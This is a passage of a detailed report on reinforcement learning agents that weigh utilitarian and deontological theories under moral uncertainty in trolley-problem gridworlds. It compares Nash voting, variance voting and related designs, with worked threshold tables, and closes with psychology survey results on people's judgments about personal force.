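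The double case exposed a worse problem with Nash voting, under which the agent only ever pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts. With ten people on the track, the switch saves a net eight lives and avoids the push, which deontology scores worst, so it looks like a sensible compromise when the credences are nearly equal. But it is no voter's first choice, so none votes for it, and a bare majority of credence in utilitarianism is enough to have the man pushed. A rule like this would never prescribe drug A in Jill's surgery.

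Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that the voters were voting too strategically because each knew its opponent's theory. To test this, they randomly assigned each voter one of three theories during training: utilitarianism, deontology or an invented "altered deontology" that scored the push -1, the switch -4 and doing nothing 0. Altered deontology was not meant as a plausible moral theory, only to keep voters from predicting their opponents. When a utilitarian voter then faced an ordinary deontological one, the agent sometimes switched the track. The boundaries between its choices were unstable, but the experiment supports their explanation.

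### Votes that cannot exaggerate

Variance voting removes the tactics by calculating each theory's votes from its scores. Theory $i$ casts a vote $V_i(a)$ on each action $a$, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total after weighting by credence:

$$V_i(a) = \frac{Q_i(a) - m_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \text{total}(a) = C_1 V_1(a) + C_2 V_2(a)$$

$Q_i(a)$ is the total score that theory $i$ gives to taking action $a$ now and to everything the agent will do afterwards. Predicting those later actions correctly matters most when the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push. $m_i$ is the average of these scores over the available actions, so an action gets a positive vote if its score is above that average.

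The denominator does the important work. It is the square root of the variance $\sigma_i^2$, which measures how widely the theory's scores are spread:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{situations}} \; \frac{(Q_i(a_1)-m_i)^2 + \dots + (Q_i(a_k)-m_i)^2}{k}$$

The program squares the distance of each of the $k$ actions' scores from the average score, averages these squares over the actions, and averages again over all the situations the agent meets. (It also adds one millionth, to avoid dividing by zero when a theory scores all actions equally.) The square root, $\sigma_i$, is the standard deviation. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten, so the votes stay the same. In the rescaling test, the agent under variance voting therefore made the same choices whether deontology scored the switch -1 or -10.

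*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equalising the variance, rather than, say, the gap between the best and the worst option, is the most plausible way to give every theory "equal say". *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post about work with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and William MacAskill on finding a principled way to put theories on one scale, says that in a certain sense the work failed. Ecoffet and Lehman also derive variance voting from Nash voting. If voters may only cast rescaled copies of their true scores, and votes have a quadratic cost, each voter does best by dividing its scores by their standard deviation. The proof makes the strong assumption that the agent's choices do not affect which situations come next, though in most problems they do.

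In their experiments, variance voting passed both tests that Nash voting had failed. In the classic case, the agent switched more readily as X rose, even with only one decision to make. In the double case, it switched when the credences were fairly similar, and it did so over a wider range of credences when more lives were at stake.

### Working out the thresholds by hand

Ecoffet and Lehman published plots but no table of thresholds. The figures below are this report's own calculations for a simplified agent that makes a single decision between the listed options, with the variance averaged over values of X spread evenly from 1 to 10. The trained agents take several steps and average over all of them, so their thresholds may not be exactly the same.

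Take the classic case. The utilitarian scores are -1 for switching and -X for doing nothing. Each lies (X - 1)/2 from their average, so the variance is (X - 1)²/4. Averaged over X this is 6.75, and the standard deviation is about 2.60. The deontological scores are -1 and 0, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. If $C_U$ is the utilitarian credence, the agent switches when

$$C_U \times \frac{X-1}{2.60} > (1 - C_U) \times \frac{1}{0.5}$$

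With five people on the track, the left side is about 1.54 times the utilitarian credence and the right side is twice the deontological credence, so the agent switches if the utilitarian credence is above 2/3.54, or about 0.57.

The double case works the same way, but with three options. The standard deviations are about 2.29 for the utilitarian scores and 1.70 for the deontological scores. The table gives the utilitarian credence above which the agent prefers one option to another.

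| People on the track (X) | Classic: switch over doing nothing | Double: switch over doing nothing | Double: push over switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | Never | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

With ten people on the track, the agent in the double case does nothing if its utilitarian credence is below about 0.14, switches if it is between 0.14 and 0.80, and pushes if it is above that. With three people, it switches only if its credence is between 0.57 and 0.80. With two, switching saves nobody, so the agent pushes if its credence is above 0.84 and otherwise does nothing.

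Raising X from 3 to 10 makes the agent much more willing to switch but no more willing to push. By the time the agent considers pushing, it already prefers switching to doing nothing, so it is comparing the push with the switch. Both save all X people on the main track, but the switch kills two people and the push kills one, so the push is better by one life whatever X is. The deontological difference of 3 points that counts against pushing doesn't depend on X either. The agent therefore needs a credence of 0.80 to push at both values of X. It is still sensitive to stakes, because more lives would make it more willing to push if pushing were the only way to save them, as in the footbridge case.

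The table also shows that the agent switches more readily in the double case than in the classic case, even though switching with three people on the track saves a net one life in the double case and two in the classic case. This happens because the double case adds the option to push the large man. The push has a deontological score of -4, which raises the standard deviation of the deontological scores from 0.5 to 1.70. The scores are divided by that standard deviation, so the deontological vote against every other action, including the switch, becomes weaker.

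### An option that nobody chooses

Ecoffet and Lehman provoked this problem by adding a "doomsday" action to the classic case. The action harms a large number of people and scores -300 for utilitarianism and -10 for deontology. Under variance voting, adding it made the agent do nothing in many situations where it had previously switched the track. It should have made no difference, because both theories rank it last and the agent never takes it.

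In the one-decision simplification, adding a doomsday button makes the utilitarian standard deviation about 54 times larger and the deontological one only about 9 times larger. The utilitarian vote for switching therefore becomes about six times weaker relative to the deontological vote against it. With ten people on the track, the utilitarian credence needed to switch rises from 0.37 to 0.78, and with five it rises from 0.57 to 0.89 (author's arithmetic). For example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism would divert the trolley away from ten people if there were no button. With the button present, the agent does not press it, but lets the trolley hit all ten.

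This is a serious fault because it violates contraction consistency, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the basic axioms of rational choice. The axiom requires that a permissible option remain permissible when other options are removed. The agent should do nothing when the button is available, but doing nothing becomes impermissible once the button is removed.

Ecoffet and Lehman argue that deleting any option that every theory ranks below some other option would solve the problem only until the designer gave a tiny credence to a third theory that favored doomsday. The designer would then have to restore the doomsday option, and the problem would return. Nash voting passed the doomsday test because its voters don't have to use votes to oppose an action that none of them supports.

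Two conditions seem reasonable for a voting rule. Under the Pareto condition, if every theory prefers one action to another, the agent should not choose the worse one. Under the second, adding an option that the agent doesn't choose should not change what it does choose. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule without randomness can meet both conditions only if it always follows one predetermined theory. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting meets the Pareto condition, so it must sometimes fail the second. They suspect that Nash voting meets the second condition and fails the Pareto condition, but they have no proof. A better measure of spread would not help, because according to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, the same conflict affects every way of rescaling theories that meets the Pareto condition without always following one theory.

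The agent could get round the theorem by drawing a theory at random, with odds equal to the credences, and following it. But it would then never choose a compromise. If one theory scores three actions 0, 99 and 100, and another scores them 100, 99 and 0, the agent would never pick the middle action, which almost completely satisfies both. Drawing at random is also dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1% opposes all technology and requires shutting down the internet forever, an agent that draws a new theory at every time step will eventually do it.

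Ecoffet and Lehman prove the Pareto condition for one decision at a time. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that methods which avoid comparing theories, including variance normalisation, can recommend a series of choices that every theory ranks as worse in expected moral value than the opposite series. The gridworld agent is probably less exposed to this problem than an agent that rescales the theories for each decision, because it uses the same standard deviations in every situation. Once these have settled, it in effect maximises one fixed weighted sum. But measuring the variances again in a new environment would change the weights.

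### How much the results depend on the numbers

Ecoffet and Lehman chose every score by hand. Variance voting makes the overall scale of a theory's scores irrelevant, but the proportions between them still matter. Nobody knows whether pushing the man is four times as bad as switching the track. The next table varies only the deontological score for the push, with three people on the track (calculated for this report, with the same simplification as before).

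| Deontological score for the push | Credence needed to switch over doing nothing | Credence needed to push over switch |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| -4 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| -100 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

At -2 the compromise disappears, and the agent goes straight from doing nothing to pushing. At -100 it switches almost regardless of its credences, because the deontological penalty for switching is tiny compared with the penalty for pushing. More surprisingly, the last column shows that making the push 25 times worse, from -4 to -100, barely raises the credence needed to push. That credence never exceeds about 0.83, however bad the push becomes. A theory that forbids killing absolutely would therefore do little more to prevent the push than one that rates it four times as bad as the switch. This follows from proportional say, which gives a theory no extra influence for assigning more extreme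 values, but no absolutist would feel that the agent had understood her view. Ecoffet and Lehman mention that strict rankings may represent some forms of deontology better, and leave that for later work.

How the agent treats ten people in danger also depends on the range of X its designers chose for training. If it had trained on emergencies with up to 100 people, the utilitarian scores would have been more spread out, and ten lives would have counted for little by comparison. In the classic case, the credence needed to switch at X = 10 would have been 0.86 instead of 0.37 (author's arithmetic).

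*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 98 trolley-style environments for testing agents, uses a strict ranking of norms. The designer chooses the order, and each norm is weighted to count for more than all the lower ones together. In one environment, five people die if the agent does nothing, three die if it flips a switch, and one man dies if it pushes him. If the norm against harming someone personally comes first, it gets a weight of 200 and the norm of minimising harm gets 1. Switching then scores 0.997 out of 1, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. If the ranking is reversed, pushing scores highest, at 0.80 (this report's arithmetic from the paper's formula). A strict ranking can express a ban on pushing that no number of lives would overturn, but it can't represent doubt about which norm should come first.

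A score can also hide the reasons behind it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, ask when it makes sense to call the behaviour of a reward-trained agent moral. They think the agent needs a separate moral reward function as a standard for its actions, and they prefer several functions to one because a single number combines different kinds of moral reasons. They do not discuss the trolley agent, but it partly meets this standard because each theory has its own function. Within deontology, though, we cannot tell from the agent's choices whether the -4 for a push stands for the use of personal force, for using the man as a means, or for both.

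Knoks and Slavkovik also criticise an older example by David Abel and colleagues, in which an agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. The agent learns to ask a companion and then do whatever the answer implies. They point out that, in this setup, killing three people is the right act in one of the two situations because the reward function makes it so. Similarly, calling a column of numbers "deontology" does not guarantee that the numbers represent deontology.

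The gridworld leaves out uncertainty about facts. The agent knows how many people are on the track and what each action will do. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should change when consequences are hard to predict. They imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of insulin or one unconscious patient. The utilitarian argument for the insulin depends on a guess about how long the blockade will last, so in one version they lower the utilitarian credence for that room from 0.6 to 0.2 and leave it at 0.6 for the patient's room. With their scores, expected choice-worthiness is 0.2 for saving the insulin and 1.2 for saving the patient. (The patient would have won without the change, by 1.2 to 0.6, so the example shows how the method works without showing that it alters a decision.)

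Szabo and Modgil prove that using separate credences for each action can lead the robot to choose the room that every theory ranks lower, which breaks the Pareto condition. They accept this drawback and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Ecoffet and Lehman, by contrast, count satisfying the Pareto condition as an advantage of variance voting.

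The evidence from the training runs is qualitative. With one run per variant, we can't tell how far retraining the agents would move the boundaries, and Ecoffet and Lehman say they set the training parameters "somewhat arbitrarily". Nash voting was often unstable. When they gave it two double trolley problems in a row, it never settled down, and they could not say whether a stable solution existed. Variance voting was steadier, although they constructed an artificial case in which it must switch between two policies forever. For the unstable experiments, they looked through the 20 plots from each run and published the one they thought best represented the equilibrium, rather than the one from the end of training.

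## An agent that must lie before it can push

In the guard case, the agent first decides whether to lie to the guard and, if it lies, then decides whether to push the man. It must do both to save anyone. Ecoffet and Lehman used this case to study the mistake of starting a plan that the agent will not finish, which an agent with only one decision cannot make.

They gave each act these scores:

| Theory | Lie to the guard | Push the large man | Trolley hits X people |
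|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0 | -1 | -X |
| Deontology | -0.5 | -4 | 0 |

Utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie because the lie itself harms nobody. Deontology counts it as bad, but only an eighth as bad as the push. The scores add up over an episode, and later scores count as much as earlier ones, so the agent's possible courses of action have these totals:

| What the agent does | Utilitarian total | Deontological total |
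|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -X | 0 |
| Lies and pushes | -1 | -4.5 |
| Lies but does not push | -X | -0.5 |

Deontology favours doing nothing, and utilitarianism favours lying and pushing if X is above 1. Neither favours lying without pushing, because the trolley still hits all X people and the agent has also told a lie. Ecoffet and Lehman call this option "strictly dominated", which is slightly too strong, since under utilitarianism it ties with doing nothing. But an agent with any credence in deontology should never choose it.

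### The illusion of control

Their agent often did choose it when they trained it with Q-learning, one of the standard methods of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning agent learns its estimates of Q, the total score for an action and everything after it, by moving them after each step towards a target. Here each theory $i$ has its own target:

$$y_i = W_i(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')$$

The first term is the score for the step the agent has just taken. The second is the best total possible under theory $i$ from the next situation onwards, so the estimate assumes that the agent's next action will be the best one under theory $i$. That assumption holds when there is only one theory, because a fully trained agent takes the best action. With two theories, the agent can't always take the action that is best under both. Once it has got past the guard, the best action is to push under utilitarianism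 and to stand still under deontology, so the utilitarian estimate for the lie includes a push and the deontological estimate does not.

Researchers who study groups of learning agents call this the illusion of control. A politician who votes to buy land for a bridge makes the same mistake if she assumes she will also win the later vote to build it.

For many combinations of credence and X, Ecoffet and Lehman's Q-learning agent lied to the guard and then let the trolley hit everyone on the track. The utilitarian vote for lying was too strong because it was calculated as if the agent would go on to push. But deontology outvoted utilitarianism on pushing unless the utilitarian credence was particularly high.

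The simplified example below multiplies Ecoffet and Lehman's scores by the credences and adds the results. Variance voting would first divide the scores by their standard deviations, so the thresholds here are illustrative and the trained agent's will differ.

Suppose five people are on the track and the agent has a credence of 0.3 in utilitarianism. Before the lie, the utilitarian estimate is -1 for lying and -5 for doing nothing. The deontological estimates are -0.5 and 0. Weighted by credence, lying gets 0.3 × (-1) + 0.7 × (-0.5) = -0.65, and doing nothing gets 0.3 × (-5) = -1.5, so the agent lies. Now it can push, which gets 0.3 × (-1) + 0.7 × (-4) = -3.1, or stand still, which gets -1.5, so it stands still. With the penalty for the lie included, its final total is -1.85, which is worse than the -1.5 it would have got by doing nothing from the start. It could not have got the -0.65 it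 expected, because that figure combines the utilitarian benefit of pushing with the deontological benefit of not pushing.

More generally, with five people on the track, this agent lies if its utilitarian credence $C_U$ satisfies $4C_U > 0.5(1-C_U)$, which requires a credence above 1/9, or about 0.11. It pushes only if $4C_U > 4(1-C_U)$, which requires a credence above 0.50. If its credence is between 0.11 and 0.50, it lies but then does not push, so the lie saves no one. The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of people (author's arithmetic). Its last column is for an agent that correctly predicts what it will do after the lie.

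| People on the track (X) | Q-learning agent lies above | Agent past the guard pushes above | Agent with correct predictions lies and pushes above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The third column is also the credence at which the agent would push in a footbridge case with no guard. Having to lie first raises that threshold only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53 with five people, because the lie raises deontology's penalty from 4 to 4.5. An agent with a credence of 0.51 would push if someone put it next to the man, but would not lie to get there. The Q-learning agent gets this case wrong too, lying and pushing at 0.51, because its deontological estimate for the lie wrongly left out the push that follows.

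The mistake occurs because the lie scores as much less bad than the push under deontology. If the lie also scored -4, the agent would need the same credence, 0.50, to lie as to push, so it would never lie and then not push. Nobody knows what the right score is. Ecoffet and Lehman note that putting the theories on a common scale would require answering questions such as whether lying to the guard is worse for deontology than the trolley hitting five people is for utilitarianism.

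### Predicting the next step correctly

Their solution, Variance-SARSA, changes one term in the target:

$$y_i = W_i(s,a,s') + Q_i(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the action the agent takes next, which may not be the one a given theory rates highest. (SARSA stands for "state, action, reward, state, action", the five things the agent needs for each update.) At each training step the theories vote, and the agent usually takes the winning action but sometimes takes a random one to keep learning what other actions lead to. The program then updates both theories' estimates using the same next action, and also updates its estimate of each theory's variance. Random actions become rarer and stop by the end of training, so the estimates no longer have to allow for accidental pushes.

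In the example with five people and a utilitarian credence of 0.3, the vote after the lie goes against pushing. The utilitarian estimate for lying therefore falls from -1 to -5, the same as for doing nothing, and the agent has no reason to lie. With a credence of 0.6, the vote favours pushing. The deontological estimate for lying is -4.5, because it includes the push. Lying scores 0.6 × (-1) + 0.4 × (-4.5) = -2.4 and doing nothing scores -3, so the agent lies and pushes.

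Training the agent on a single weighted sum of the scores would also avoid the illusion, but variance voting's weights depend on what the agent does. Ecoffet and Lehman use a result by Russell and Zimdars to show that variance voting is equivalent to training on such a sum once the variances stop changing, so the agent's behaviour stabilises if the variances do.

In one artificial case, the variances never settle and the agent has to keep switching between two policies. Two theories have a credence of 0.5 each, and the agent first chooses between two branches. One branch scores 100 under the first theory and 0 under the second, and the other does the reverse. Each branch also contains a decision that matters much more under the theory that the branch favours. Whenever the agent takes the second theory's branch, that theory's variance rises to 1,300 while the other's is 1,252. Dividing by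 a larger standard deviation weakens the second theory's vote, so the first theory wins and the agent changes branch, and then the same thing happens in reverse. An agent that took each branch half the time would be stable. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm that they think could learn to do this, but they did not test it.

In the guard case, the correction worked. The agent trained with Variance-SARSA either did nothing or lied and pushed, depending on its credences and on X. Ecoffet and Lehman write in their main text that it never lied without pushing, but in the caption to their plots they note rare cases in which it did, which they attribute to instability in training. The guard case was the only one of their experiments in which variance voting was unstable. They plotted the agent's choices every 500,000 steps, and the boundary between doing nothing and pushing kept moving back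 and forth around the same position. The votes have to be very precise near that boundary, because a small error can make the agent lie and then not push. They suggest that reducing the size of the updates as training goes on might fix this.

Nash voting also largely avoided the illusion when a vote's cost was proportional to its size, but the agent sometimes lied without pushing when the cost was the square of the vote's size.

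Correct predictions help only with options that the agent has found. Ecoffet and Lehman imagine a hidden fail-safe button on the trolley that takes a complicated sequence of actions to reach. An agent that explored too little would learn to choose between lying and doing nothing, even though pressing the button would be better under every theory.

### Bans and ranked rules

Later researchers do not seem to have reused the guard environment. They have built other kinds of moral agents and tested them on other problems or not at all. The rest of this section is therefore the author's own reasoning about how these designs would handle the guard.

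The simplest alternative to scoring a lie is to forbid it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a moral "shield". Before the agent chooses, the shield removes any action that would breach the agent's obligations, which it derives from facts about the situation using default rules in a fixed order of priority. If such a shield forbids lying, the agent can never get past the guard, so it does nothing whether there are two people on the track or ten. Also forbidding it to push would make no difference.

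If the designer trains a utilitarian agent without a shield and then adds one that forbids only pushing, the agent lies because it expects to push, and the shield then stops it from pushing. This is another example of the illusion of control, caused here by the shield instead of a rival theory. If the shield is there during training, the agent learns that lying achieves nothing, but it may still lie because lying has a utilitarian score of 0. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a small penalty for lying.

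*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) places an agent on a grid with a bridge, where it may push people into the water if it collides with them. The environment can give separate rewards for different objectives, including rescues and pushes, and it reports when the agent has broken a rule against pushing people in. The agent bases its moral decisions on reasons, not on these rewards, but it uses reinforcement learning to find the moves that will fulfil an obligation. Unlike the agent in the guard case, which has to push someone deliberately, this agent pushes people by colliding with them.

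The closest later environments are the trolley problems in MoralityGym, which Rosen and colleagues built for agents with ranked norms. An agent there can move in four directions, stay where it is, or interact with whatever is next to it, which flips a lever or pushes a person one tile away, but it cannot lie. By default, it gets 100 points for reaching its destination and loses one for every step, so its task doesn't involve saving people, and the benchmark measures its moral conduct separately. Rosen and colleagues tested existing methods for training safe agents and found serious limitations.

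Suppose a designer added a guard and gave the agent three norms: do not lie, do not push anyone, and minimise harm. In the two of the six possible rankings that put minimising harm first, the agent lies and pushes whenever X is above 1. In the other four, a prohibition comes first and the agent does nothing. Either prohibition has this effect, because the agent cannot push without lying and has no reason to lie without pushing. Once X is above 1, putting more people on the track doesn't change what any of these agents does.

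Doing nothing scores higher than lying without pushing under all six rankings, but sometimes only slightly. With five people on the track and the ranking "do not push, minimise harm, do not lie", MoralityGym's formula gives the norms weights of 20,200, 200 and 1. Doing nothing then scores 0.99020 out of 1, and lying without pushing scores 0.99015. Someone looking only at the overall score could easily miss that the agent had deceived the guard needlessly. If the norm against lying came first, the same lie would lower the score to about 0.01.

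### Double effect as a test of plans

The deontological scores in the guard case reflect the doctrine of double effect only through the large penalty on the push. A program could instead check the doctrine's conditions directly. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) mention several systems that judge plans by ethical theories or ranked principles, but object that these systems assume the outcome of every action is certain. That assumption holds in the guard case, where the agent knows what each action will do.

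The program could apply a version of Thomson's test by removing the harm from the predicted events and checking whether the plan still reaches its goal. In the guard case, if the trolley does not hit the large man, it hits the people on the track. The plan therefore fails the test no matter how many people are in danger, because the doctrine weighs good against bad only when the harm is a side effect.

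The guard's false belief is also a means, so whether the lie fails too depends on which effects the designer counts as bad. If the designer lists only injuries and deaths, the lie passes.

A program that checks one action at a time would allow the lie, because the lie injures nobody. It would then forbid the push, after the agent had already lied to the guard and reached the man. A program that checked the whole plan first would stop the agent before it lied. It would still face Foot's problem of closeness, because a designer could get the push past the test by entering "a heavy body blocks the track" as the means and the man's injury as a separate effect.

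### Looking back from every outcome

Kolker and colleagues' own system compares whole plans. It is based on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which you imagine looking back on your decision after each possible outcome. The aim is to find a decision you would not regret, given what you knew when you made it.

The program considers every plan and every outcome the plan might have. For each, it constructs an argument that the plan was the right choice. An argument for another plan attacks this one if two things are true under some moral theory: the other plan's outcome was better, and the other plan could also have been expected to do better. Bad luck alone is therefore no ground for an attack. The program then calculates how unacceptable each plan $\pi$ is:

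$$N(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h) \times (\text{number of attacks on } \pi \text{ if } h \text{ happens})$$

$P(h)$ is the probability that the plan leads to outcome $h$. The program chooses the plan with the lowest total. The people responsible for the system rank the theories, possibly with ties, instead of giving them credences. A theory cannot attack a plan if a higher-ranked theory prefers that plan.

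Kolker and colleagues tested this on a story about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes without insulin, and his next delivery is 200 minutes away. If he takes Carla's insulin, she has a 10% chance of dying in the same interval. He can leave money to compensate her. When the concern for Carla ranked above the concern for Hal, the program chose a plan that put her at no risk. When the two ranked equally, it chose a plan that put her at some risk, with an unacceptability of 0.109. It still chose to steal when the researchers added an absolute ban on theft with the same rank, though the unacceptability rose to 0.237. Each calculation took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop.

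In the guard case, the program would never lie without pushing. Before it compares any arguments, it discards every plan that is worse than another under one theory and no better under the rest, which rules out lying alone. The remaining plans are to do nothing or to lie and push. If utilitarianism ranks higher, the agent lies and pushes whenever X is above 1. If deontology ranks higher, it does nothing.

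When the two theories have equal ranks, the plans tie. Utilitarianism makes one attack on doing nothing, and deontology makes one attack on lying and pushing, so both plans have an unacceptability of 1. They tie with two people on the track and with ten, because an attack counts the same whether the better plan saves one more life or nine more. Kolker and colleagues break ties by choosing the plan with the lower practical cost. If cost were the number of steps, the agent might leave ten people on the track because walking over to the guard adds steps.

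Splitting deontology into a ban on lying and a ban on killing, each ranked equal to utilitarianism, would break the tie differently. There would be two attacks on lying and then pushing but only one on doing nothing, so the agent would do nothing. An agent that used credences could divide deontology's share between the two bans, but an agent that uses ranks counts each new rule in full.

### Credences that depend on the context

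The starting credences might come from surveys about simple, artificial dilemmas. Szabo and Modgil lower the credence in utilitarianism when consequences are hard to predict. They would also lower the credence in rule-based theories in unforeseen emergencies, which make rules less reliable, and in a theory that demands heroic sacrifices when a more modest option is available.

Each such factor assigns a reliability between 0 and 1 to a theory's verdict on an action. In one version, the program multiplies the credence by the reliability, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For the firefighting robot's insulin room, a utilitarian credence of 0.6 and a reliability of 0.1 give 0.06, against 0.4 for deontology, so the rescaled utilitarian credence is 0.13. The other version takes the lower of the credence and the lowest reliability, which gives 0.2 after rescaling. This version is more cautious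 because a good score on one factor cannot make up for a bad score on another.

Szabo and Modgil support the proposal with proofs and worked examples. One example shows that it can break the Pareto condition. Two kinds of utilitarianism both prefer saving the insulin to saving the patient. The first scores these options 1 and 0, and the second scores them 4 and 3. The credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room, which gives a weighted total of 2.2, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's room, which gives 2.61. The robot saves the patient because the credence for that room has shifted toward the second theory, which scores both options higher.

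The same thing can happen with the guard. Suppose five people are on the track and the agent starts with credences of 0.5 in utilitarianism and deontology. The consequences of a lie are hard to predict, so the designer assigns a reliability of 0.25 to the utilitarian verdict on any plan that includes lying. Multiplying the credence by the reliability and rescaling lowers the utilitarian credence to 0.2 for those plans and leaves it at 0.5 for doing nothing.

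| What the agent does | Total with fixed credences | Total with adjusted credences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | -2.50 | -2.50 |
| Lies and pushes | -2.75 | -3.80 |
| Lies but does not push | -2.75 | -1.40 |

With fixed credences the agent does nothing, but with adjusted credences its best plan is to lie and then not push. Under utilitarianism, the five people count for -5 whether or not the agent lies. Lowering the utilitarian credence for the lie makes their deaths or injuries count for less, and this reduction is larger than the penalty for lying. The agent correctly expects not to push, but it tells the pointless lie anyway because that plan scores highest.

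The result also depends on where the utilitarian scale starts. If the utilitarian scores counted lives saved instead of people harmed, doing nothing would get 0 and lying without pushing would get -0.4, so the agent would do nothing. Both scales express the same preferences. With fixed credences, the choice of scale has no effect, because adding a constant to all of a theory's scores changes every option's total by the same amount. If the credences differ between actions, a designer would have to justify the zero point as well as the scores.

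## Surveys of whether people would push

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that a designer could set an agent's credences by surveying the people it will affect. Psychologists have surveyed people about trolley problems since the 1990s, mostly to find out which features of a case make people accept a killing that saves more lives. The agent's single score for a push combines features such as personal force and the use of the victim as a means. Researchers can separate these in a survey by writing a story in which the victim is still used as a means but no personal force is involved.

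### Touch, distance and force

In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues wrote four versions of the footbridge case and paid people in public places in New York and Boston $3 each to judge one. A workman wearing a large, heavy backpack is on the footbridge, and a bystander called Joe can save five other workmen by making that workman fall in front of the trolley. Joe is too light to stop the trolley with his own body, and there is no time to take the backpack off.

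In one version Joe pushes the workman with his hands, and in another he pushes him with a pole. In the other two he flips a switch that opens a trapdoor under the workman. The switch is right beside the workman in one of these and far away in the other. Participants said whether it was morally acceptable for Joe to do this, yes or no, and then rated how acceptable it was on a nine-point scale. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, reprinted the paper with these average ratings, where a higher number means more acceptable:

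| How Joe makes the workman fall | Joe is close | Joe touches him | Personal force | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.89 |
| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 4.15 |
| Opens a trapdoor from beside him | Yes | No | No | 5.14 |
| Opens a trapdoor from far away | No | No | No | 5.02 |

The hand and pole versions differ only in whether Joe touches the workman, and their ratings did not clearly differ (p = 0.23). The two trapdoor versions differ only in distance, and their ratings did not clearly differ either (p = 0.74). The pole and nearby trapdoor versions differ only in personal force, and the trapdoor's rating was about one point higher (0.4 standard deviations), a gap that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.006).

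Earlier researchers thought the push seemed so bad because it involved touching the victim. Greene and colleagues concluded that touch has no effect and that the earlier finding was due to personal force. Their paper gives good evidence that force has an effect but weaker evidence that touch has none. Only 72 people judged the pole version, and the published standard errors are consistent with touch lowering the rating by up to about a point, as much as force did (author's arithmetic). The paper also lists 620 participants, but the four groups add up to 468.

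The paper gives average ratings, not the percentage of people who approved. Greene and colleagues say their key results also held for the yes-or-no answers.

They repeated the test with a different story and 91 online volunteers. In the story, a speedboat is too heavy to reach five drowning swimmers in time unless someone gets rid of a passenger who cannot swim. On a scale where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory, pushing the passenger out by hand averaged 2.28 and pushing him out with an oar averaged 2.33. Accelerating so sharply that he tumbled off the back averaged 3.3. Personal force clearly lowered the ratings, while touch again made almost no difference. Even without force, the average rating was below permissible.

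Personal force is narrower than "violence". Shooting a man does not count, because an explosion drives the bullet rather than the shooter's muscles. Greene and colleagues leave open whether pulling a person or throwing something at him counts.

### Force and intention together

In all four footbridge versions, the workman's body stops the trolley. To test whether personal force matters when the victim is not used as a means of saving the others, Greene and colleagues gave 366 more people one of four other stories, in which Joe uses a switch to divert the trolley from five people.

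Two of the stories use Thomson's looped side track. In the loop case, the man's body stops the trolley, as in her version. In the "loop weight" case, a heavy weight behind him stops it, so his death is a side effect. In the other two stories, the victim is on a narrow footbridge between Joe and the switch. In one, Joe accidentally knocks him off while running to the switch, though he can foresee that this will happen. In the other, Joe deliberately pushes him out of the way.

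Greene and colleagues then checked their results against ratings that Cushman and two other researchers had collected in 2006 for 19 other dilemmas. Those ratings used the scale from forbidden to obligatory, so the two columns below use different scales.

| Type of harm | New stories (nine-point scale) | Earlier dilemmas (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended, with personal force | 4.98 | 2.92 |
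| Intended, without personal force | 5.89 | 3.58 |
| Side effect, with personal force | 6.25 | 4.53 |
| Side effect, without personal force | 5.85 | 4.25 |

In the new stories, people rated the deliberate push about a point below the other three cases, whose ratings did not differ reliably. They rated running into a man and knocking him to his death no less acceptable than flipping a switch, even though it involves both touch and personal force. People seem to object to force mainly when the agent intends the harm.

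Intention had different effects in the two sets. In the new stories, it affected the ratings only when Joe also used force, as the almost equal ratings for the two loop cases show. In the earlier dilemmas, intended harm was less acceptable than a side effect even without force, though the gap was smaller than with force. Other researchers had found a difference between the two loop cases. Greene and colleagues attribute that difference to the other researchers' wording, which called the victim a "heavy object" in one story but not in the other.

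They also admit that their label for the deliberate push is debatable. Joe has to push the man aside, but he doesn't need him to fall, let alone die. The harm is "intended" only if it is close enough to what Joe is trying to do, which is the problem Foot raised with the stuck caver. A strict supporter of double effect might therefore move the deliberate push to another row of the table.

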